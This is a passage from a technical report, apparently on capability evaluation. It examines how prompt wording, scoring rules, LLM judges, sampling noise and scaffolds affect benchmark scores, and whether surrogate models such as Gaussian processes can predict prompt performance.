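Liu and Chu measured both quantities for 12 prompt templates in non-frontier models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts of equal meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still grew. By contrast, an image classifier they examined brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers.

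A plausible reason for the difference is that language models learn to predict the next word, and a text's wording and layout help with that. Sclar and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify a prompt's format from the hidden state at least 98% of the time. Sadrieh cites work that found models group prompts more by shared words than by meaning.

The Taylor formula gives the largest possible change, and the actual change may be much smaller. A straight-line approximation may also be poor at a distance of 70. To test whether distance causes the sensitivity, Liu and Chu forced the hidden states of two prompts to match at one layer. This consistently reduced the sensitivity, but some reduction was expected because the later layers then had more similar inputs. Even if the Taylor account is right, it explains why scores can differ but doesn't show that the differences have no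 pattern.

### The same spread with and without a pattern

A large gap between the best and worst prompt doesn't by itself make scores unpredictable. Suppose an evaluator writes five versions of an instruction and tries each with and without a colon before the answer. The table shows two possible arrangements of the same ten scores.

| Wording | Case 1, no colon | Case 1, colon | Case 2, no colon | Case 2, colon |
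|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

Both cases have a spread of 0.44, so they would look equally sensitive in a report that gave only the spread. The evaluator could test wordings 1 and 2 with and without a colon, then use the average for each format to predict the other six scores. In case 1 the averages are 0.59 with a colon and 0.21 without, and no prediction is wrong by more than 0.03. In case 2 the averages are 0.41 and 0.39, and the typical error is 0.20, about the same as from predicting the overall mean.

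Performance in case 2 might still depend on a feature that the evaluator didn't record. Lu and colleagues found such a feature for the order of examples in a prompt. They had the model label text it had generated, and preferred the orders for which it used the labels evenly. On the sentiment task with the largest GPT-2, the orders chosen this way averaged 82% accuracy, compared with 67% for all orders. The method needed no correct answers, but it required extra runs of the model because the feature couldn't be measured from the prompt's text alone.

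As with ReElicit, looking for more features makes false patterns more likely. In case 2, five prompts score about 0.6 and five about 0.2. A meaningless yes-or-no feature that applies to five of the ten prompts has a 1 in 126 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If a language model proposed 100 such features at random, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one separated the groups perfectly.

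The effect of one prompt feature can also depend on others. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* reports five experiments that tested every combination of several prompt features on GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The order and labels of the options biased the models' answers, and the size of the bias depended on how the prompt framed the question and whether it asked for a justification. A surrogate that allows for interactions between features could learn these effects, given enough trials.

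It also matters whether a surprising score is high or low. A surrogate fitted to GPT-4o's results with the other 29 separators would have predicted a score near 70% for the question mark, which is almost 40 points too high. That error would not have hurt an evaluator looking for the model's best performance, because the best separator scored only 9 points above the average. A rare prompt that scores far above the rest would be a much more serious problem, because the surrogate would give the evaluator no reason to try it.

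## How much of the variation is scoring error and sampling noise

A model's score can fall even when its answers are as good as before, because the scoring program doesn't recognise some correct ones. It can also fall by chance. If scoring errors and chance cause most of the large gaps between similar prompts, the model is more predictable than its scores suggest. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from such errors.

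### Scoring by rules and scoring by a judge

Hua and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all well behind today's best models. They used six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On the multiple-choice tests, the templates varied the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

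The researchers scored the models in two ways. The first used rules that varied by benchmark. On the three multiple-choice tests, the rules took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, rather than a written answer. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, they counted the words shared with a reference answer, so "Fifty years" got half marks if the reference was "50 years". On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they extracted the final expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the reference. The second method gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference and the model's written answer, and used it to judge whether the two answers matched.

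On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under the rules, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. Under the judge, the mean was 0.90 and the standard deviation 0.005. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 under the judge, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 0.025.)

They also ranked the models under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed. Three students then marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates.

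| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rank correlation, rules | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same verdict under all templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 closed | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | all 7 | no rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

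The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.92 overall. It was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students also agreed least with each other. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave almost the same results. Using a judge also cut the standard deviation for the older Llama 2 7B from 0.14 to 0.018, so the finding isn't explained by newer models being steadier.

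The results on MATH show that rules can work as well as a judge if they recognise equivalent answers. The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret, because the two methods differ in how they get the answer as well as how they mark it. Gemma 2's lowest accuracy, 0.25, is what guessing would give with four options. Several templates ask for a sentence such as "The answer is [choice]", so the model wouldn't write the option's letter first, and the letter's probability at that point may mean little.

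Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that these probabilities are often extremely small when a prompt doesn't state the task clearly, which makes the choice between options almost random. On multiple-choice questions, the spread between prompts was 20–30% with minimal prompts but only 2–3% with clear instructions. An evaluator would normally write clear instructions, so the smaller figure is more relevant.

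### Answers that change while the average holds

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the students gave the same verdict under all templates for only 26 of the 50 questions (52%). On the other 24, Gemma 2 was right with some templates and wrong with others. Its average accuracy still varied little, as in the earlier example where two templates led to correct answers on different questions. If each of those 24 questions were a coin toss under every template, the score on 50 questions would have a standard deviation of 4.9 points. On 500 questions of the same kind, it would be 1.5 points.

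In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) link the effect of these changes to task difficulty. They ran nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that varied the wording, solved examples, temperature and other settings. When classifying film reviews, the models were 95–97% accurate and gave the same answer in all 24 configurations on 81–94% of the reviews. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92% of the variance in consistency. The type of change mattered little, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues treat the changes as different sources of noise.

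If that is right, a surrogate loses little by ignoring small changes in wording. But tests of dangerous capabilities often use tasks that a model solves only sometimes, and its answers are least consistent on those tasks, so the evaluator would need many tasks or repeated runs to measure each configuration well.

### Sensitivity that remains

Some sensitivity appears even with newer models and clear instructions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the questions themselves and asked the models to reply with an option's letter. They grouped the changes by type and averaged the largest loss in each group over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos and similar damage to words lowered scores by up to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, both of which have since been superseded. Paraphrases lowered Claude's score by only 0.4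 points and the open models' scores by 1.2 or less, but they lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. Padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or line breaks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points.

These figures may include some measurement error. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so they call their estimate of the prompt's share of the variance an upper bound. Taking the largest loss in each group also picks out unlucky results. An evaluator searching for good prompts can avoid typos, so the losses from paraphrasing and padding matter more.

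*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a smaller effect on MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. Prompt wording, including its interactions with other factors, accounted for 2.7% of the variance.

### Errors that judges make

A judge can misgrade an answer by not following the reference it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference. When the replacements were random answers of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often relied on what it had learned in training instead. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. On questions that are too hard for it, a weak judge might likewise reject a correct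 reference that conflicts with what it learned in training.

Whether a judge more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones depends on the judge and the reference answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60–65% of the errors by the three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that relied on reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

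Scoring errors do more harm when they depend on the configuration. If a judge made the same errors under every configuration, all scores would shift together and the ranking would stay the same. If a judge instead accepts wrong answers that sound confident, the search will favour configurations that produce them, because it selects for high measured scores.

Judges are less reliable when they have no reference answer. Messing had three judges rate the safety of responses. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges each compared pairs of responses to ten questions. Rewording the judges' instructions changed the preferred response in 5 of the 20 cases.

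### Cliffs made by scoring rules

A parser, the program that extracts an answer from the model's text, can work on one format and fail on another, so two configurations that solve equally many tasks can get sharply different scores. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a parser that treats every full stop in a number as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. A German answer of 1.000, meaning one thousand, would become 1.

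Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured scoring error for 36 open models on 15 tasks. They asked each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer, then compared rule-based scores with those from a language-model judge that agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. On mathematics, rule-based scoring lowered Llama 3 70B's score by 30 points, 29 of them because the parser couldn't extract answers. The 3B version lost only 7 points. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 32B lost 24 points and fell 18 places in the ranking. The parser could extract nearly all its answers, and most of the loss came from errors in comparing them with the reference.

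These losses show how large a cliff can be, and that a rule that works for one model can fail for a larger model from the same family. They don't show how often changing the prompt creates a cliff, because they come from changing the model while keeping the instructions fixed.

A cliff can make a search reject the best configuration. Suppose a prompt that asks for detailed explanations raises the share of tasks solved from 0.50 to 0.60, but the parser now recognises 40% of the correct answers instead of 95%. The measured score falls from 0.475 to 0.24. More runs won't correct this, because the parser makes the same error each time. The surrogate then predicts a low score for the prompt, and the search avoids it.

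As with recipe 7, a Gaussian process with a single lengthscale fits the jump poorly, and *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) shows that the predictions blur near the boundary. A tree can split at the jump, but only if one of the recorded settings identifies the format.

If the evaluator saves the model's answers, they can often correct the scores by marking those answers again with a better rule or judge, without rerunning the model. Counting the unreadable answers for each configuration would show where the parser fails.

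Not every formatting failure is a scoring error, however. A tool call that the scaffold can't parse may cause the model to actually fail the task. Better scoring of the final answer wouldn't remove the cliff, but repairing the scaffold might. Hua and colleagues tested no agents, so their results are little help in estimating how often unparsed tool calls cause task failures.

### The gap that chance produces

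Even with perfect scoring, a score depends on which questions the evaluator happens to draw. Suppose a model can answer half of all questions of some kind, and the evaluator draws 100 of them at random. The number it answers correctly has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so the standard error of its percentage score is 5 points. If 12 prompts all have this same 50% accuracy and each is tested on its own 100 questions, their scores will still differ. The highest and lowest of 12 independent normal values differ by 3.26 standard deviations on average, so the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 16 points.

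Using the same 100 questions for every prompt reduces this gap. If the evaluator happens to draw hard questions, they lower every prompt's score together. To show how much luck remains, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a single result into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The variance in scores on individual questions has two parts. One comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the other from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. Suppose that, whichever prompt it gets, the model has a 0.9 chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the test and a 0.1 chance in the other half. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 is between questions and 0.09 is within them. Testing every prompt on the same questions removes the first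 part from comparisons between prompts, and averaging over repeated runs reduces the second.

| Test of 12 equally good prompts | Standard error | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one run | 5.0 points | 16 points |
| Different questions, four runs | 4.3 points | 14 points |
| Same questions, one run | 3.0 points | 10 points |
| Same questions, four runs | 1.5 points | 5 points |

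Wang found a similar benefit when comparing models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Using the same questions for each model and averaging over runs reduced the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Testing prompts on the same questions doesn't remove all the sampling noise. If one prompt suits algebra questions and another suits geometry, their ranking still depends on how many of each the evaluator happened to pick. Greedy decoding makes a prompt's answers mostly repeatable, but a trivial rewording can still change the answers to borderline questions. To average out this variation, the evaluator would have to test several wordings, because repeating the same prompt would mostly give the same answers.

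A surrogate can account for random noise through the noise variance v, which is part of what geostatisticians call the nugget. The earlier example used v = 0.01, the variance of a score on 25 independently drawn questions when accuracy is 0.5. With 100 questions, v falls to 0.0025, and the prediction for the closely correlated configuration rises from 0.48 to 0.51, because less of the tested score of 0.60 is likely to be luck. Repeated runs also lower v, but at four runs per configuration, a budget of 60 trials covers only 15 configurations.

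### Noise that varies between configurations

A standard Gaussian process uses the same noise variance v for every trial, but the noise in a pass rate depends on the accuracy. With 100 separately drawn questions, the noise variance is 0.0025 at an accuracy of 0.5 and about 0.0005 at 0.05. Noise also varies with the type of task. In Messing's safety test, the variance between repeated ratings was 0.001 for specialised advice and 0.033 for sex crimes.

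The same problem occurs when researchers tune smaller machine-learning models. In *HEBO*, Cowen-Rivers, Lyu and colleagues (2020) ran 50 settings ten times each on every one of 108 tuning tasks. One statistical test rejected constant noise in 72 of the tasks, and another did so in 73. Transforming the scores to even out the noise significantly improved the Gaussian process's fit on 58 tasks but significantly worsened it on 25.

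Searches that test promising configurations on more tasks produce scores with unequal noise. Suppose the true scores of a group of similar prompts have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Most trials use 84 tasks, which gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. One prompt has been tested on only 15 tasks, so its noise is about 0.12. If that prompt scores 0.50, a surrogate fitted with a noise level of 0.05 for every trial estimates its true score at 0.40. With the correct noise level, the estimate is 0.33. The overestimate could lead the search to waste its next trials on similar prompts.

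In this case the evaluator knows how many tasks each trial used and can give each trial its own noise variance. *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization* (Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues, 2021) estimates an unknown noise level by running each chosen configuration several times. The paper found that a standard search tended to test the noisiest of three equally good options. Its method also subtracts a penalty for noise. An evaluator looking for the best performance may not want that penalty, because an attacker may be able to try several times and keep the best result.

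A few runs give only an imprecise estimate of the noise. With four runs and normally distributed noise, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 80% of the variance itself. Makarova and colleagues therefore fit a second Gaussian process to the variance estimates, so that the estimate for each configuration also draws on runs of similar ones. This works only if the noise level also varies smoothly from one configuration to the next.

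## Whether similar prompts get similar scores

Measuring how similarity in score changes with distance across many pairs of prompts tests more directly whether nearby prompts have similar true scores than comparing the best and worst prompts does. The gap between the best and worst doesn't show this, even with perfect scoring and a good estimate of the noise.

### Two measures of smoothness

The older measure, autocorrelation, comes from research on evolutionary search. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) credits the original version to Weinberger. A program takes a random walk through the possible solutions, making one small change per step, and correlates scores a given number of steps apart. If scores one step apart have a correlation of 0.75, the correlation length is −1/ln(0.75), or about 3.5 steps. Smoother landscapes have longer correlation lengths.

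For prompts, distance between embeddings can replace the number of steps. Researchers group pairs of prompts by distance and compute the correlation between the two scores within each group. They usually use cosine distance, which is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 1 for embeddings at right angles. Studies of other systems suggest that this measure matters for surrogates. For example, *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems* (2024) found a strong correlation between ruggedness and how well models predicted the performance of configurable software.

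The second measure, the semivariogram, comes from geostatistics. For all pairs of prompts at roughly distance d, it is

γ(d) = ½ × the average squared difference between the two scores

For a Gaussian process with signal variance s², noise variance v and correlation ρ(d), the expected value is

γ(d) = v + s²(1 − ρ(d))

With the signal variance of 0.04 and noise variance of 0.01 from the earlier example, γ is 0.02 for pairs with a correlation of 0.75 and 0.046 for pairs with a correlation of 0.10. It levels off at the total variance, 0.05, for unrelated pairs. This level is called the sill. The nugget is the value just above distance zero, and equals the noise variance. The range describes how quickly the curve rises from the nugget to the sill, and corresponds to the kernel's lengthscale.

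The nugget also includes any real difference in scores that the embedding misses, such as the effect of a line break. An evaluator can estimate the noise alone by running the same prompt several times. If the nugget is much larger than that estimate, the embedding is missing something that affects performance.

### Hintze's two sets of prompts

*Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) measured autocorrelation on the single task of finding errors in short statements. The test covered ten types of error, including grammar, logic and physics, with ten cases of each. Each case paired a correct statement with a copy that contained one error. Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024, checked the statements, and a second copy of the model scored its responses.

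The first set of prompts came from one template, which told the model to check a statement and pay attention to some of the ten error types. Using every combination of types gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 prompts. The second set contained 1,000 prompts from a novelty search, which repeatedly varied earlier prompts and favoured new ones that were far from their neighbours in the embedding.

In the first set, the correlation was highest for the closest prompts and decayed smoothly with distance. In the second, it was low for the closest prompts, peaked at a distance of about 0.3 and then fell. Nearly all ten error types showed this peak in the second set. In the first set, the correlation decayed smoothly for some error types but not others. Hintze concludes that the first landscape is smooth and the second rugged, so the way researchers generate prompts affects how smooth the scores appear.

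A surrogate could, however, learn more from a neighbour in the rugged set, if that neighbour is at the right distance. In Hintze's plots, the correlation peaks at about 0.6 in the rugged set but only about 0.15 in the smooth one. Knowing one neighbour's score explains a share of the variance equal to the square of the correlation, which is about 36% at the rugged set's peak and 2% in the smooth set. *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* (2020) uses 0.15 as a rough dividing line between smooth and rugged landscapes, so Hintze's smooth set barely counts as smooth by that measure.

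Noise may explain the low correlation in the first set, where scores clustered around 0.5 and ranged from roughly 0.40 to 0.65. With 200 statements per prompt, an accuracy of 0.5 has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If 1,024 equally good prompts were each tested on different statements, the best and worst scores would differ by about 23 points by chance. Testing every prompt on the same statements reduces that gap, but the prompts in the first set may still have been nearly equal in quality, which would leave few real differences for a surrogate to predict.

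### The random walks

Hintze also simulated improving a prompt in small steps, by running 100 random walks from each of the 50 worst prompts in a set. Each step moved to a random prompt within a fixed distance, and the simulation recorded the best score found. In the first set, the average best score rose from 0.458 to 0.61 once steps of up to 0.063 were allowed. In the second set, it stayed near 0.086 until the limit reached 0.4 to 0.5, and then rose to 0.54. Hintze takes this as confirmation that small edits can't escape local optima in the second set.

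A simpler explanation is that the walks had few or no prompts within reach. The closest two prompts in the second set were 0.102 apart, so no walk could take a step when the limit was shorter than that. Many prompts probably had no neighbour at somewhat longer limits either, because the novelty search had favoured prompts that were far apart. The walks moved whether or not the score improved, so a local optimum couldn't have trapped them. A walk that can visit many prompts will probably find a good one even if the scores have no pattern.

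### Semivariograms of optimized prompts

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, fitted semivariograms to prompts from three automatic optimizers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from 2025 that is well behind today's frontier. One task was to turn descriptions of financial formulas into executable expressions, another was to label financial entities in text, and the third, AppWorld, was a set of agent tasks in everyday apps. Zhu and colleagues embedded each prompt with an OpenAI model, grouped the pairs into 15 bins by cosine distance, and fitted a curve in which

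ρ(d) = exp(−d/a)

where a is the range.

| Task | Prompts | Range | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial formulas | 85 | 0.17 | 5.9 points | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.18 | 7.2 points | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Entity labels | 96 | 0.66 | 4.4 points | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the range as the distance at which scores become effectively uncorrelated, but their formula gives a correlation of 0.37 at that distance and 0.05 at three times the range. For embeddings of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so their curve is the squared exponential, a common Gaussian process kernel. Its lengthscale, the square root of the range, is 0.42 for financial formulas and 0.81 for entity labels.

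Ignoring noise, testing one neighbour at distance 0.1 removes about 31% of the signal variance on financial formulas and 74% on entity labels. If all the variation in the table were signal, the remaining standard deviation would be 4.9 points for formulas and 2.2 for entity labels. At distance 0.3, the reductions in variance fall to 3% for formulas and 41% for entity labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest that entity labelling is smoother because a rule that separates one family of labels also helps with others.

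Noise reduces these figures, especially on AppWorld, where the optimizers scored prompts on only 90 tasks. At an accuracy of about 0.7, sampling noise could account for up to 0.0023 of the variance, or 45% of the sill. One neighbour at distance 0.1 would then remove about 18% of the signal variance instead of 32%.

### Prompts that survived selection

Zhu and colleagues used only prompts that had entered an optimizer's pool of the two best so far. The searches produced about 270 candidates per task (three optimizers, three runs of each, ten rounds per run and three candidates per round), and at most 96 entered the pools. If a small edit ruined a good prompt, the edited version would usually have been left out, so the real landscape may have more sharp drops than the fitted curves show.

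Each optimizer also built new prompts from earlier ones and kept those that scored higher, so prompts from neighbouring rounds would tend to be similar in both text and score. A surrogate can use that pattern within the same search, but it may not hold for a prompt written from scratch.

The choice of embedding matters too. Zhu and colleagues truncated thirteen entity-labelling prompts that were too long for their embedding model. Leaving those prompts out changed the range only from 0.66 to 0.64, but this doesn't test a different embedding. Hintze used a smaller embedding model, so distances in the two studies aren't comparable. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) found only weak correlations between how close test questions are in an embedding and how similarly models behave on them. These correlations varied with both the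 embedding and the benchmark, and they may be different for instructions.

### How clusters distort autocorrelation

Zhu and colleagues object to estimating autocorrelation directly, because the usual formula compares every score with one overall mean. If prompts form clusters with different average scores, a score from a good cluster and one from a bad cluster lie on opposite sides of that mean and produce a negative correlation. The semivariogram uses only the difference between two scores, so a pair within one cluster gives the same result whatever the cluster's average.

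Clusters could also produce a peak like Hintze's. Suppose one cluster of prompts has a true score of 0.50, another has a true score of 0.10, and scores within each cluster vary only through noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the closest pairs all come from the first cluster, the correlation between their scores is zero. If the pairs at distance 0.3 come equally from the two clusters, with both members of each pair in the same cluster, the correlation is 0.98, because one score reveals the cluster and so predicts the other score. Yet γ is 0.0009 at both distances, so the closest pairs are just as similar in score as the pairs at distance 0.3.

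Scores in Hintze's second set ranged from near zero to above 0.6 with several peaks, which fits the idea of clusters but doesn't prove that they caused the pattern. A semivariogram of the same prompts would help show whether they did. The evaluator should look at the average in each bin as well as the exponential curve, because the curve's correlation can only fall with distance and would hide any peak, real or false.

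### Predicting which rewordings succeed

*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) tested how well one can predict from a prompt's text alone whether a model will answer correctly. Its dataset, PromptSET, contains 11,469 questions from two question-answering benchmarks, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with nine rewordings of each. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, answered every version.

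On TriviaQA, the best method was a trained text classifier, which correctly predicted whether a model would answer a prompt correctly about 66% of the time. The reported precision and recall imply that the models answered 45–48% of these prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right 52–55% of the time. On HotpotQA, the models answered only about 11% of prompts correctly. Always predicting failure would have been right 89% of the time, but the most accurate method was right only 71% of the time. Asking a language model whether it could answer was no better, and Llama predicted success on almost every prompt.

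These results are weak evidence against surrogates because the methods had no scores from other wordings of the same question, which a surrogate would use. Razavi and colleagues found that this information helps, since a model that answered the original question correctly usually answered more of its rewordings correctly. Rewordings closer to the original were also more likely to succeed. Some rewordings may have failed because they changed the question. In one example, the original asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the rewording asks for a "geographical location". The model answered with the confluence in Sudan instead of Khartoum.

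A method can also do well on PromptSET by recognising easy questions, without knowing which wording works best. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by testing every prompt on the same 625 software requirements, which models had to classify as functional or non-functional. A language model reworded each of 100 pairs of class definitions in 90 ways, and the study ran all 9,000 versions on five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

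A random forest using 124 measures of grammar and word length explained 42% of the variance in average F1, a score that combines precision and recall. A linear model explained only 16%. The forest reduced the typical error from about 0.075 to 0.057. Definitions with dense noun phrases, long words and many conjunctions tended to do worse. The most useful features were similar across all five models.

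The forest trained on about 8,100 prompts at a time, far more than an evaluator with 60 trials would have. Because the researchers didn't keep rewordings of the same definitions together when they split the data, each held-out prompt had about 80 closely related prompts in the training set. The forest may have learned which families of prompts do well. That would still be a form of smoothness, but it wouldn't show that the forest could predict the score of a new family.

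With few prompts, features can look more useful than they are. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used groups of five paraphrases to look for features of judge prompts that predicted agreement between models. Features such as length, syntax and verb choice seemed to explain 26–48% of the variance, but random groupings explained just as much.

### PromptEval: sharing information between prompts

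Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the accuracy of many prompts from a few answers to each. Their method, PromptEval, borrows a model from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

where θ describes how good the prompt is and β how hard the question is. A prompt with θ = 0 has a 73% chance on a question with β = −1 and a 27% chance on one with β = 1. Getting the harder question right is therefore better evidence for the prompt. PromptEval can give each prompt its own θ, or calculate θ from an embedding or from features such as line breaks and colons. For each prompt, it then combines the observed answers with predictions for the untested questions.

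Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval with older open models on three benchmarks. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, 200 answers spread over 100 prompt templates give only two per template, so each template's average accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval estimated the distribution of accuracy much better than those averages did, even with a separate θ for each prompt, so that part of the improvement doesn't depend on similar prompts getting similar scores. Embeddings improved the estimates further, which is some evidence that they track performance. Formatting features did poorly on LMentry, a set of simple language tasks.

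The median was easy to estimate from 200 answers, but the extremes usually needed more. This is a problem for elicitation, because Polo and colleagues treat the 95th percentile as the score an expert prompt engineer could achieve. PromptEval's model also assumes that a question is equally hard under every prompt. Sadrieh found that the best template often changes from question to question, which suggests that this assumption is only approximately true. The proof that PromptEval's estimates converge depends on the model being correct.

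Within single MMLU subjects, the best and worst templates typically scored about 10 points apart, and different models showed no clear shared preferences. Much of that gap could be chance. Suppose 100 templates were equally good and the model had a 0.9 or 0.1 chance of answering each question correctly, as in the earlier example. With about 246 questions, the average for a subject, the expected gap between the best and worst templates would also be about 10 points. If most of the differences were chance, models would not agree on the best template.

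### Meaning, format and where the evaluator looks

The best evidence for smoothness comes from changes to a prompt's instructions. SAGE's optimizers added and revised whole rules, and Lin and colleagues predicted scores from named properties of instructions more accurately than by guessing the mean. By contrast, scores along Sclar and colleagues' chains of formatting edits were no more regular than chance. Scores could therefore vary smoothly with a prompt's meaning but irregularly with its format.

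Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, define a prompt's sharpness by the worst result among its close paraphrases. They divide a prompt into constraints (such as the output format), advice on method, and style. In a prompt for counting objects, the constraint might be to give only the final number, and the style might be a friendly tone. In their tests with older models, rewording the constraints lowered scores the most and rewording the style lowered them the least. Their scoring required an exact match, so some of the drop came from answers the parser couldn't read. An evaluator could avoid this by keeping the output format fixed while varying the rest.

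Whether similar prompts get similar scores also depends on the region that the evaluator samples. Prompts from one template may be so similar in quality that noise hides any pattern, while very diverse prompts may have no close neighbours. A surrogate fitted to successful prompts may be useful for revising them but unreliable for a completely different prompt. Smoothness also depends on the task, and it is hard to tell in advance which tasks will be smooth. For example, financial formulas and AppWorld have almost the same range, although the tasks have little in common.

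An evaluator can test for smoothness directly, but the test takes many trials. Suppose they use 20 of their 60 trials on ten separate pairs of similar prompts. With the variances from the earlier example and normally distributed scores, γ should be 0.02 if scores within a pair have a correlation of 0.75, and 0.05 if they are uncorrelated. If the evaluator counts an estimate of 0.02 or less as evidence of smoothness, uncorrelated scores would pass only about 5% of the time. But scores with a correlation of 0.75 would pass only 56% of the time, so the test would miss real smoothness 44% of the time.

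## Whether the effects of scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning can be predicted

The evaluator's search has five settings besides the prompt. A surrogate can learn their effects from few trials if each choice has about the same effect whatever the other choices are, for example if the planning scaffold adds 5 points with any tools and recipe. It needs far more data if the effect of one choice depends on the others. Published measurements seem to conflict on whether a scaffold's effect stays the same, partly because researchers report it in different units.

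### Gaps of 48 points and 0.3% of the variance

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold often affects scores more than the choice between similarly capable models. Some of their evidence comes from a public leaderboard with 50 coding tasks, where scores in the SWE-Agent and HAL Generalist scaffolds differ by 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 for GPT-5 and nearly 48 for o4-mini. All three are older models.

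Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They ran three recent open models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on 642 coding tasks in each of three scaffolds. The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. Most of the rest was variation between individual runs that none of the three factors explained.

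These percentages make scaffolds look less important than they are. Each run either passes or fails, so at a success rate of p the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), and

standard deviation between scaffolds = √(share of variance × p × (1 − p))

If scaffolds account for 0.3% of the variance in outcomes, the standard deviation between their success rates is 2.7 points when the average success rate is 50%. Dan and colleagues' agents succeeded 94% of the time, which lowers the standard deviation to 1.3 points. Task difficulty and luck mostly determine the outcome of a single run, but a difference of a few points between scaffolds is still visible over the same 642 tasks.

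The units explain only part of the disagreement. If two scaffolds' success rates are 48 points apart, their standard deviation is 24 points, which would account for 23% of the variance at an average success rate of 50%. The scaffolds also differed, because SWE-Agent is a coding scaffold, while HAL Generalist has to handle many kinds of task. Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds that all work well for coding, on tasks where scores near 100% left little room for differences. Gaps that researchers collect to support an argument are also likely to be larger than usual.

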